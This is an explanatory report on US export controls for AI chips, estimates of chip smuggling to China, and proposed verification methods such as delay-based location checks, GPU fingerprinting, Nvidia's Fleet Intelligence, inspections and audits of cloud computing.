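# Chip location verification and the conditional sale of AI chips

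## Why are AI chips restricted, and what would it mean to sell them on conditions?

Chip location verification is any method that lets someone other than a computer chip's holder confirm roughly where the chip is. Interest centres on AI chips, the data-centre processors that companies use to train and run AI models. The United States restricts exports of the most capable ones, but its officials often cannot tell where a chip goes after the first sale. A reliable check might let them replace some refusals with conditional sales, in which a buyer can have the chips as long as it meets stated terms.

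Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers to improve its output. Most of the work is multiplication, and graphics processing units (GPUs) can do many multiplications at once. Developers link thousands of GPUs to train a leading model and need many more to answer its users' requests. The American company Nvidia dominates the design of these chips, with AMD its main American rival, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. Huawei's Ascend line is China's best-known alternative, but Chinese developers have relied heavily on foreign chips. Of 22 notable models built only in China whose training hardware was public, just two had been trained on Chinese chips by 2025, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think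 tank.

The US government's stated reason for exploiting that dependence is mainly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports and enforces the controls. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the things a rival could develop with enough American computing power. BIS also has a commercial aim. When it opened the way for one powerful chip to go to China in January 2026, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued in a BIS press release that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology industry. Much of the policy's unsteadiness comes from trying to serve both aims.

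### How an export licence works

A licence requirement means that an exporter must get permission before shipping, not that the sale is banned. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination, the buyer and the buyer's purpose. BIS grades chips mainly by total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

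US export controls continue to apply to a chip after it is first exported. Someone who re-exports it from Malaysia to China, or passes it to a new owner inside Malaysia, may need a licence just as the first exporter did, and a foreign reseller who ignores this can face US penalties. But *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the companies that build its chips into servers are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips. They must ask questions when they see warning signs, and they cannot avoid liability by choosing not to investigate.

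The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and other agencies review each license application under a published policy. Under a presumption of denial, refusal is the default, and the applicant has to give them a reason to depart from it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the particular sale without that default. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips bound for China from the first policy to the second. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

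A presumption of denial is the closest this system comes to a ban. A licence with conditions is the next step away from it. The buyer gets particular chips, and someone makes promises in return, such as to screen the customers who will use them. Approved-buyer status shifts the scrutiny from the shipment to the company. Under a programme called Data Center Validated End User, BIS vets a data-centre operator in advance. The operator can then receive chips without a licence for every order, provided it keeps inventory logs and reports twice a year. With cloud rental, the customer receives no chip and sends its work over a network to machines that someone else owns. Unrestricted sale is at the far end of the range and leaves the seller with almost no say over the chip.

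These arrangements differ in how much control the supplier keeps, as well as in how much computing power the customer gets. A rented cluster can provide as much computing power as a purchased one, but its owner can switch the service off, which gives the owner more control than most licence conditions do.

US policy has moved back and forth across this range. The first broad controls on advanced chips date from 7 October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) widened them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From November 2023 a licence requirement also covered companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, even when they operated elsewhere (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued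 the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into tiers, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. In April 2025 BIS began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the earlier limits, and it relented in July. That December President Trump said the United States would allow H200 sales to China in exchange for a 25% fee. JD Supra reports that the January 2026 rule put this policy into effect. BIS then tightened the controls. On 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it began to require licences for chips going to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repealed the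 Diffusion Rule. Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where exported chips are.

### How many chips go astray

Diversion is the movement of a chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald describes the usual pattern: a shell company or distributor legally imports GPUs into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment can contain anywhere from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. Ordinary trade offers many opportunities for diversion. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. He added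 that many chips never enter the United States, where police could stop them, because they are made abroad. *Covert Compute*, Kondi's (2026) study for the research group C4ADS, lists university purchases among the routes by which restricted Nvidia chips likely reach China.

Prosecutors have brought large cases over the diversion of AI chips, though courts have yet to test most of the allegations. In the biggest indictment, from March 2026, they accuse people at the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company, including $510 million worth that they say reached China in April and May 2025 alone. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025, before these cases, that there was no evidence of any diversion, but press reports at the time already suggested otherwise.

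Individual cases reveal only the smuggling that was detected, so researchers have tried to model the rest. Grunewald and Fist published the first widely quoted estimate in June 2025. They simulated two routes: shell companies that buy small lots from resellers, and working cloud businesses that serve as fronts, buying in bulk and sending part of each order on to China. Using inputs from press reports, they estimated a median of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The median has since been quoted without the range, for example on the CAIS Action Fund's campaign page *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*.

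The most detailed estimate so far of how many chips have been smuggled into China comes from *Diversion and resale* (Juniewicz, 2026), an April 2026 report for the research group Epoch AI. It uses two methods to estimate the total through the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. The first takes the cases alleged in indictments and press investigations, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales them up to account for undetected smuggling. This gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of grey-market vendors inside China, where selling the chips is legal, by the volume each might handle, which gives a median of about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would be roughly a third of China's computing capacity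 at the median and most of it at the top of the range.

That interval is wide largely because of one guess. Juniewicz assumes that about a quarter of diversion comes to light, a rate based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smugglers get caught as often as tax evaders. Super Micro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, also account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total in the case list, and the evidence against Megaspeed is contested (the model allows for the possibility that it smuggled nothing). The published estimates are close to one another, but they are partly built on the same work, so they provide less independent confirmation than their closeness suggests. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk reached 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 by extending the CNAS figures, and the grey-market half of the Epoch AI model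 borrows its method and several of its inputs from CNAS.

Customs records provide a more independent test. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) interprets this gap as a likely sign of smuggling. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026), from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates the suspicious trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more for 2026. It also states that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. It treats the trade as suspicious because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines.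 The dollar figure is rough because the customs category includes ordinary servers and countries often report different figures for the same trade. The gigawatt figure draws on the firm's private data, which outsiders cannot check.

The combined evidence shows that chips are smuggled on a large scale. It is unclear whether smuggled chips make up a tenth of China's AI computing power or half, partly because nobody routinely records where the chips are.

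### The regulator's dilemma

In AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips will end up after the initial export. It relies on licensing and trade data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and some inspections abroad. Its 2025 budget was $191 million for all its work, which covers every kind of controlled good.

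Even Nvidia can have trouble locating the chips it designs. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them, leaving more than a third unaccounted for. Nvidia later said that visits to further warehouses had turned up "substantially" all the rest, but it did not say how many were at each site, so outsiders still have to rely on Nvidia's word. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

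In its case for the Chip Security Act, the CAIS Action Fund describes two poor options for a regulator in this position. The regulator can restrict sales broadly, which hinders smugglers but also turns away honest buyers and may send them to Chinese suppliers. Or it can approve more exports and accept that some chips will leak. Southeast Asia has now had both policies. Until November 2026, most buyers in Malaysia or Singapore could import advanced chips without a licence, and chips leaked on the scale just described. The new rule requires a licence for every buyer there except those headquartered in America, even if the buyer has never diverted a chip. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to the region, and Nanos and colleagues report that server makers have told customers they cannot deliver machines already on order.

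Verification is supposed to avoid this choice by letting a regulator tell honest buyers from smugglers and treat them differently. But the campaign page makes the choice sound starker than it is. CNAS also recommended rewards for whistleblowers, notification to BIS whenever a chip changes hands, and a larger budget, all of which would reduce leakage without any signal from the chip. Feldgoise, who favours location checks, told Tavenner that they would make smuggling more expensive, but that nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost would deter. Even if verification shows that a buyer is honest, a government may still refuse to sell.

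### Where, who and what for

A chip's location does not show who is using it or for what. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, gives the example of a GPU in a Singapore server, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. A seller may therefore want to check the user, and also the use, since the same company can run a shopping site on its GPUs one day and military research the next. Avellar and Grunewald sort verification methods by whether they check location, user or use. They rate the best near-term methods for checking location as highly effective, and none of the methods for checking users or uses above medium.

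Megaspeed's known business fell into that gap. It installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time. The servers would all have passed a location check. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power, and a perfect location check would have exposed only the smuggled ones. The November 2026 rule targets the rented ones. Whether it applies depends on where the user is headquartered, how much computing is supplied and what the computing is used for, with an exemption for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run.

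Proof of location could remove much of the reason to refuse a sale to a buyer in Malaysia, provided the buyer can also show who its customers are. It would help a buyer in China very little, because American officials already know which country the chip is in and worry about how it will be used there.

Any of these checks gives an outsider information about equipment the buyer has paid for, and some conditions would also give the outsider power over it. A buyer might accept this in exchange for chips it could not otherwise get, especially if a clean record led to lighter terms. It would have less reason to accept if the sale would have gone ahead anyway, or if the terms stayed the same however long it complied. Checking may open access to AI chips or only prolong the seller's control over them.

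## How can anyone tell where a chip is?

A regulator has to locate an exported chip from a distance, inside a building that somebody else controls, and sometimes against the owner's wishes. This is harder than locating a phone, which finds its own position to within a few metres for an owner who wants that position to be right. A location check on an AI chip has to be trustworthy even when the owner wants it to give a false answer.

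### Three ways to locate a machine

Much of the later work builds on *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The paper sorts existing methods by where the evidence about a chip's position comes from.

The simplest method is for the chip to report its own position. A GPS receiver finds its position by comparing signals from several satellites, and with a clear view of the sky it can be accurate to about 3 metres. But AI chips usually sit in metal racks inside buildings full of electronics, and AI Frontiers notes that satellite signals often cannot get through the walls. Ordinary GPS signals are also unencrypted, so a receiver has little way to distinguish genuine signals from forged ones. In 2013, researchers at the University of Texas used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course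 while its instruments showed nothing wrong.

Another way to locate a chip is to infer its position from nearby equipment. Mobile networks locate a phone from the masts it can reach, and websites guess a visitor's country from their internet address. In cities, methods that use masts or wifi can be accurate to between 50 and 500 metres. For an AI chip, these methods would typically require an antenna, and they depend on public network protocols with a long record of abuse.

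In delay-based location verification, often called ping-based, a trusted computer at a known place, the landmark server, sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Brass and Aarne put the precision at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, far worse than GPS, but still prefer this method for data centres. The chips there are already on a network and probably need no new hardware, and the result depends on a physical limit instead of a location reported by the chip. The lower precision is less of a problem because export officials usually need to know only which country a chip is in.

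A source in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes one of the looser variants, in which neighbouring machines regularly confirm to one another that they are all still there. This shows only that the machines have stayed together, not where they are. To move one without being noticed, someone would have to move the whole group.

### From registration to a distance

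An unsigned plan, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes in detail how to carry out delay-based verification. It draws on interviews with seven professors.

Before a chip is sold, the manufacturer stores a secret key in a secure part of it and issues a certificate that lets others verify signatures made with that key. A registry can then record who bought the chip and where it should be running. Without a registry, a check might show that a chip is near Osaka, but nobody could tell whether it was supposed to be there.

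After delivery, the owner has to let the check in. Data-centre firewalls normally block unexpected messages from outside, so the owner must open a path for the landmark servers. That makes the check something the buyer takes part in, a bit like filing a return, and Brass and Aarne stress that it would not allow outsiders to monitor a chip unilaterally. (Some buyers see it very differently, as a later section explains.)

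A landmark server then sends the chip a challenge, a message containing an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The signed reply is a form of attestation, a cryptographic proof of the chip's identity. Because the number is new each time, an old reply cannot be reused. Most GPUs cannot run the exchange alone, so the CPU in the GPU's own server relays the messages while the GPU does the signing.

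The scheme would need both attestation and timing. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes a different scheme based on 5G mobile networks, notes that Nvidia's existing attestation service confirms the state of a chip's firmware but reveals nothing about its physical location. Timing alone would show only that some machine had answered the landmark.

The landmark measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply. It repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest result. Congestion and detours can lengthen a trip but cannot make it quicker than a direct one, so the shortest time is the most informative. The signal has to go there and back, which is why the formula for the distance divides by two:

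maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre. If the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 km away. It is probably much closer, because the 5 milliseconds include the time the chip took to sign its reply and any extra time the signal took to follow bends in the cable.

The 500 km figure assumes that the signal travelled through fibre. In a vacuum, light covers about 300 km per millisecond, so the same reply would allow a distance of 750 km. This wider limit is safer because no signal can travel faster than that, but it is harder for an honest owner to satisfy. When Brass and Aarne tried it on real internet timings, they judged that it would often fail to confirm that a nearby chip was nearby, perhaps in more than half of cases. A regulator must therefore either trust an assumption about the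 network or accept many unresolved results.

One landmark places the chip within a circle around itself, and several place it where their circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how software can then pick the most likely point in the overlap. The unsigned plan would also have the landmarks ping one another regularly to learn how long a message usually takes to cover a given distance in their region. It would then use a curve that holds for about 95% of those measurements. This gives a tighter estimate than the physical limit does, but the estimate is sometimes wrong.

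### What a slow reply means

A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow reply can also come from a nearby chip, because internet traffic seldom takes the direct route. Brass and Aarne give the example of a message from Moscow to New York, which might travel 11,050 km through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, although the direct distance is about 7,500 km. They also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul.

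So the check can show only that a chip is close enough to a trusted server that it cannot be in a forbidden country. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Grunewald likewise writes in Transformer that a successful check lets officials rule out that the chip is further away than it should be. A slow reply is a reason to try again, and the unsigned plan would flag a chip only after a consistent pattern of slow replies over hours or days.

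Brass and Aarne work through a case with real internet timings. A Japanese company buys a controlled chip, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. If the company installs the chip in central Tokyo, a signal takes 4.665 milliseconds to travel one way between the two cities. (They use one-way times, so they do not halve the result.) The chip can be at most 4.665 × 200 = 933 km from Osaka, which rules out China. If the company instead resells the chip to a buyer who installs it in Shanghai, the one-way time is 24.24 milliseconds and the radius is 4,848 km, which covers Japan and much of China. The chip could still be in Japan, but nobody has proved that it is, and Brass and Aarne consider that sufficient reason to investigate.

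The timings are averages between data centres in those cities, not measurements from AI chips, so the example only illustrates the arithmetic. If the calculation used the speed of light in a vacuum, the Tokyo reply would allow a radius of 1,400 km, which reaches the Chinese coast, and the honest buyer would fail the check. A landmark in Tokyo itself would solve this problem, so an honest buyer's result depends heavily on where other people put the servers.

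### Why the accuracy figures disagree

Estimates of how accurately a chip can be located vary. Brass and Aarne give a range of 10 to 1,000 km, while the Center for AI Safety, which supports the Chip Security Act, gives about 50 miles (80 km). According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026), Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. These figures are compatible, because accuracy depends mainly on how far the chip is from the nearest landmark and how direct the connection is.

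By the formula, a landmark can confine a chip to within 32 km over fibre only if it receives the reply in about a third of a millisecond. The landmark would have to be in or near the same city, with an almost direct line to the chip. For 80 km the reply can take 0.8 milliseconds, and for 1,000 km it can take 10, which might be long enough for a landmark in a neighbouring country.

For *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) rented GPUs from cloud providers and timed signals between those machines and reference points at published positions. For two of the GPUs, they used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices.

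| Rented GPU | Usable reference points | Tightest distance limit | Gap between estimated and claimed site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 168 | 79 km | within 44 km |
| Nvidia V100 | 167 | 298 km | within 270 km |
| GPU said to be in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | not stated |

The B200's limit of 79 km is almost exactly the Center for AI Safety's 50 miles, and it came from a device less than a millisecond away. The V100 had about as many reference points, but the nearest reliable one was farther away. For the GPU in Sofia, the researchers timed signals from the machine to distant servers that treat such messages as low priority. The resulting limit was loose, excluding New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik.

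One of the 169 devices in the B200 test returned a time of under a millisecond, which was physically impossible given how far away its registered location was. Its result was inconsistent with all the others, so Alpay and Alpay concluded that the registered location was wrong and discarded the device. A regulator would need to cross-check its landmarks in the same way, since every distance is measured from where the landmark is thought to be.

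Some of the best accuracy figures are medians, so half of the estimates are worse. The low end of the IAPS range comes from a method with a median error under 10 km, given excellent landmark coverage. The unsigned plan cites errors of about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and similar precision in the United States with 450. The size of the larger errors matters more than the typical error to someone deciding whether to accuse a buyer of smuggling, but the published summaries give little information about it.

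Location checks need to be more accurate in places closer to restricted countries. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 2,000 km from the Chinese mainland, so a landmark there could rule out the mainland for any chip that responded within 10 milliseconds, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. This makes Malaysia, where the evidence of smuggling is strongest, one of the easier places to check. Seoul is only about 600 km from the Chinese port of Qingdao, and the Polish city of Gdansk is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. Near such borders, the unsigned plan proposes denser landmarks or antennas that receive authenticated satellite signals. But even accuracy to within 20 miles is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart, so a chip moved across town to a different company could still pass.

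### Landmarks, costs and a prototype

Brass and Aarne expect that several dozen landmarks at most would be enough to monitor for smuggling. The Americas, Africa, Australia and Western Europe are far from the restricted countries and would need only a few each. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia would need about one for each major city or subregion. AI Frontiers estimates that fewer than 500 would give good accuracy anywhere in the world, which is harder than showing that a chip is outside China.

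The landmarks can be ordinary servers, which a regulator or chipmaker could rent from cloud companies. Brass and Aarne estimate that each one would cost roughly $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Forty of them would cost $140,000 to $380,000 in the first year, which fits their overall estimate of less than $1 million to build the system and maintain it for several years.

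Avellar and Grunewald give a much higher figure: under $1 million for the firmware plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. They cite the 2024 report for this figure, although that report's own total is lower. A denser network would explain some of the difference. At the 2024 prices, 500 landmarks would cost $1 million to $3.25 million a year to run, which overlaps only the bottom of the newer range. Still, $12.5 million would buy only about thirty of the servers that SemiAnalysis found reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia, so cost is not what has held location checks back.

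The engineering also looks manageable. Nvidia's data-centre chips already contain the security hardware, so the remaining work is mostly firmware and software. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he did not think it would be much work for Nvidia. Developers have already built a prototype for the H100, a chip one generation older than Nvidia's current ones. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary and give no accuracy figure for it. It shows that the H100 can take part in a location check, but not how well a large system would perform.

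Brass and Aarne left open who should run the system. Avellar and Grunewald would have chipmakers write the firmware and operate the landmarks, while BIS would periodically ask exporters or owners to run a check. That suits an agency with a small budget, but it means chipmakers collect the evidence about their own customers.

### Recognising a chip without its key

All of this relies on the key staying secret. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design its security features to withstand the most advanced attacks by someone who physically possesses the chip. They propose identifying each chip by its physical quirks instead. No two GPUs are manufactured exactly alike, and the small differences affect the timing of their internal operations.

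Their test uses those differences to identify a chip. A GPU contains many processing units that work in parallel. The software makes them race over many rounds to read and increase a shared counter, and records the values that each one reads. The order in which the units reach the counter varies from chip to chip, so these values serve as a fingerprint. Each test starts from a number called a seed, which changes the conditions of the race, so the same chip gives a different fingerprint for each seed. Before a sale, the manufacturer would record the chip's fingerprints for many seeds. Later, a landmark would send the chip one of those seeds as a challenge and compare the response with the recorded fingerprint.

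Tee and Happel tried this on 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs, running each of two seeds ten times per GPU, for 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the registered record and the other two to test whether the software could identify the right chip. It did so 98.8% of the time from a single run, and 100% of the time when they took the better match of two runs (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

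These are good results from a small sample. With hundreds of thousands of chips there would be far more near-matches, and Tee and Happel expect to need more fingerprints per chip. They have yet to show that a fingerprint survives years of use, transport or a change of temperature. The run time is also a problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while a signal takes a few thousandths of a second to reach a landmark. If the run time varied by 1%, it would add 29 milliseconds of uncertainty, equivalent to 2,900 km of fibre distance. The fingerprint can already help identify which chip is answering, but the run time must be much steadier before the method can be used to locate the chip.

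Alpay and Alpay instead fingerprint GPUs by mapping how long each processing unit takes to reach different parts of the memory. Their map hardly changed over six hours of heavy use, and any customer renting the GPU can make one without Nvidia's help. But the two chips they told apart were different models, which are easier to distinguish than 24 copies of the same model.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

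Nvidia built the first large-scale location check, which it initially offered as a convenience for customers. Reuters revealed the software in December 2025, in a story that also appeared as Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). The software uses the delay-based method, with Nvidia operating the landmarks. An Nvidia official told Reuters that it would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to give a sense of a chip's location, about as accurately as other internet services can.

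Nvidia's public description, *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management* (2025), instead emphasized watching for overheating, wasted power and failing parts, using an optional service that customers would install themselves. Nvidia planned to publish the code for the program on customers' machines so that outsiders could inspect it. The program would send data to Nvidia but could not change anything on the GPU, and Nvidia said its chips contained no tracking hardware or kill switch. In this report's terms, the service is a reporting mechanism, which supplies information but cannot stop the chip from working.

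By May 2026 Nvidia had named the service Fleet Intelligence and made it free to anyone who owned or operated its data-centre GPUs. *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* (2026) explains how Nvidia confirms a chip's identity. The GPU measures its own firmware and configuration and signs the measurements with a certificate stored on the device. A separate Nvidia service compares them with the values that genuine firmware should produce and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on request. Neither of Nvidia's posts explains how the software estimates location, so the public account of that method comes from an unnamed official's remark to Reuters.

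Fleet Intelligence can monitor three generations of chips, but it offers attestation only for the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The third is Hopper, which includes the H100 and the H200. Washington has cleared the H200 for sale to China. The H100 prototype suggests that the obstacle is Nvidia's software, since Hopper chips can also prove their identity. In December 2025 the Nvidia official said that the company was examining options for Hopper.

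Nvidia soon moved to require the service for some customers. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) reported that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. Then, on 30 November, Nvidia announced in *NVIDIA Announces Expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. The announcement describes the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that shipped products are still there.

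Nvidia puts current coverage at more than 100,000 GPUs, which is fewer than one customer, Megaspeed, has imported. Voltgrid News observes that the announcement gives no starting date, no list of chips and no penalty for a company that declines, and does not specify whether BIS will receive the data outside an audit. The requirement covers a type of business that has featured heavily in smuggling investigations, but it does not mention other buyers, such as universities and ordinary companies.

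Some of the affected companies seem willing to accept it. Richard Rudometkin is head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional hub in Malaysia, where exports have needed a licence since November. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the new licensing rules were "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed screening, but that his company would promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that would help to win approval. Nvidia has made the check a condition of buying its products, but BIS has not said that a buyer who installs it will get a licence any sooner.

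### Chips that cannot answer

A chip can answer a landmark's challenge only when it has power and a network connection. Chips in shipping containers or warehouses cannot respond, so a delay-based check cannot detect diversion between export and installation while it is happening. A smuggler can use a shell company to divert the chips before anyone switches them on.

A regulator would eventually notice that a registered chip had failed to report from where it should be, or had stopped reporting. Missing reports can have innocent causes, because chips break and new data centres wait months for electricity. To make them informative, a licence would have to set a deadline for the first check and oblige owners to report resales, failures and retirements. Even then, the regulator might find out months after the chips had gone, when it could still refuse the importer's next order but could no longer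 recover the missing chips.

The value of a successful check also depends on who holds the chip. Brass and Aarne distinguish between companies that would be ruined by being caught cheating, firms that will spend money on evasion as long as it stays secret, and states that do not care whether anyone finds out. They expect delay-based checks to deter the first group and probably the second. They make no such claim about well-resourced states, though the checks would raise a state's costs and might catch an occasional mistake.

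The method therefore gives good evidence about a commercial data centre in Malaysia whose owner hopes to keep buying chips, but weaker evidence about a facility that a hostile government controls. Where the stakes justify the expense, a regulator can also send someone to inspect the site. According to *5G CATS*, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology considers ping-based checks and physical inspection the most feasible combination.

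## Which other conditions can be attached to a chip?

A chip can be in the right building and still be used by the wrong customer or for the wrong purpose, so a seller who cares about either needs conditions beyond location. Inspections, audits and company records can partly meet this need, and officials could start on most of these measures within a year. Other proposals would build the conditions into the chip itself, which could allow much more control, including disabling the chip.

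### Checks that leave the chip alone

Avellar and Grunewald describe ten methods that they think could be in use within about a year. Delay-based location verification is the only one that needs new firmware on the chip. BIS could carry out the other nine itself or require exporters to do so as a condition of an export licence. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest using private auditors accredited by BIS, though no such scheme exists yet. They rely on companies because BIS has little money and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency in 2027, more than double its 2025 budget, but they expect even that to be too little.

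The most direct method is for an inspector to visit a data centre, pick a random sample of chips and compare their serial numbers with the records. Those records are often poor. BIS knows the running total of chips it has licensed for shipment to a buyer, but not which chips are in the building today. Only Data Center Validated End Users, the operators BIS has approved in advance, must keep inventory logs. Even without a list, an inspector can notice when a building is far too small to hold the chips that should be there.

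An owner can also fake what inspectors see. According to the 2026 Super Micro indictment, the defendants put serial-number stickers on non-working replica servers to stand in for machines that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors test whether the equipment runs and look for tampered labels. A stronger check is to switch on a chip and have it prove its identity with its secret key.

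An auditor can inspect a site by video instead of travelling to it, either through fixed cameras, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material, or by directing an employee who carries a camera through the building. The video feed could be synthetic. To make faking harder, the auditor can make unpredictable requests, such as asking the employee to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Fixed cameras can also watch one another, and laser scanners can independently check for movement, so that a faker would have to fool two kinds of sensor at once.

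A more unusual idea is to have owners send in chips for inspection. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by an established courier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff would check and return them. A few requests can expose large-scale diversion, and the size of the fleet hardly matters. If an owner has secretly sold a third of its chips, six random requests have a 91% chance of including at least one that is gone. If it has sold a tenth, 22 requests give a 90% chance. If it has sold one in a hundred, the same chance takes about 230 requests.

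The burden on the owner looks small. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips in which about 0.45% needed physical replacement each year. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 chips already replaces about 45 a year, and 22 return requests would increase that number by about half. Newer liquid-cooled systems may be harder to take apart. BIS would also need a registry of owners, secure storage at its posts and staff who can recognise a replica or a swapped serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. A smuggler who still had access to a chip might fly it back in time, so meeting the short deadline does not by itself prove that the chip was in the country. The deadline is much more of a problem for a smuggler who has sold the chip.

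### Checking customers and their computing

None of this reveals who is using the chips. Exporters rely on "know your customer" checks for that. They collect a buyer's ownership records, directors' names and intended use, and compare them with US lists of restricted companies and people. Avellar and Grunewald want exporters to trace ownership more thoroughly in high-risk cases, using software that searches corporate filings for hidden links. The software can miss links that aren't in its database. The checks happen before the sale, so they cannot show that a buyer changed owners or took on a new customer a year later. Independent auditors could confirm that exporters did the checks, but an exporter that wanted to avoid scrutiny might not report a customer.

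An auditor can also check whether a buyer's stated use fits its business. For example, an unusually large order from a small biology laboratory would warrant further questions. A front company can defeat this check by claiming to be in a business that needs a lot of computing.

Cloud companies have better evidence, because they bill for what their customers use. An audit of a cloud provider would add up the computing that each customer received:

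total operations = peak operations per second × share of peak used × seconds × number of chips

If a customer rents 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and runs them at 40% of their peak for 30 days, the total is about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is a tenth of the 10<sup>26</sup> at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a training run. A customer could stay under a limit by renting from several providers at once, so Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. The November 2026 rule on remote access makes such audits more immediately useful than they were when Avellar and Grunewald wrote.

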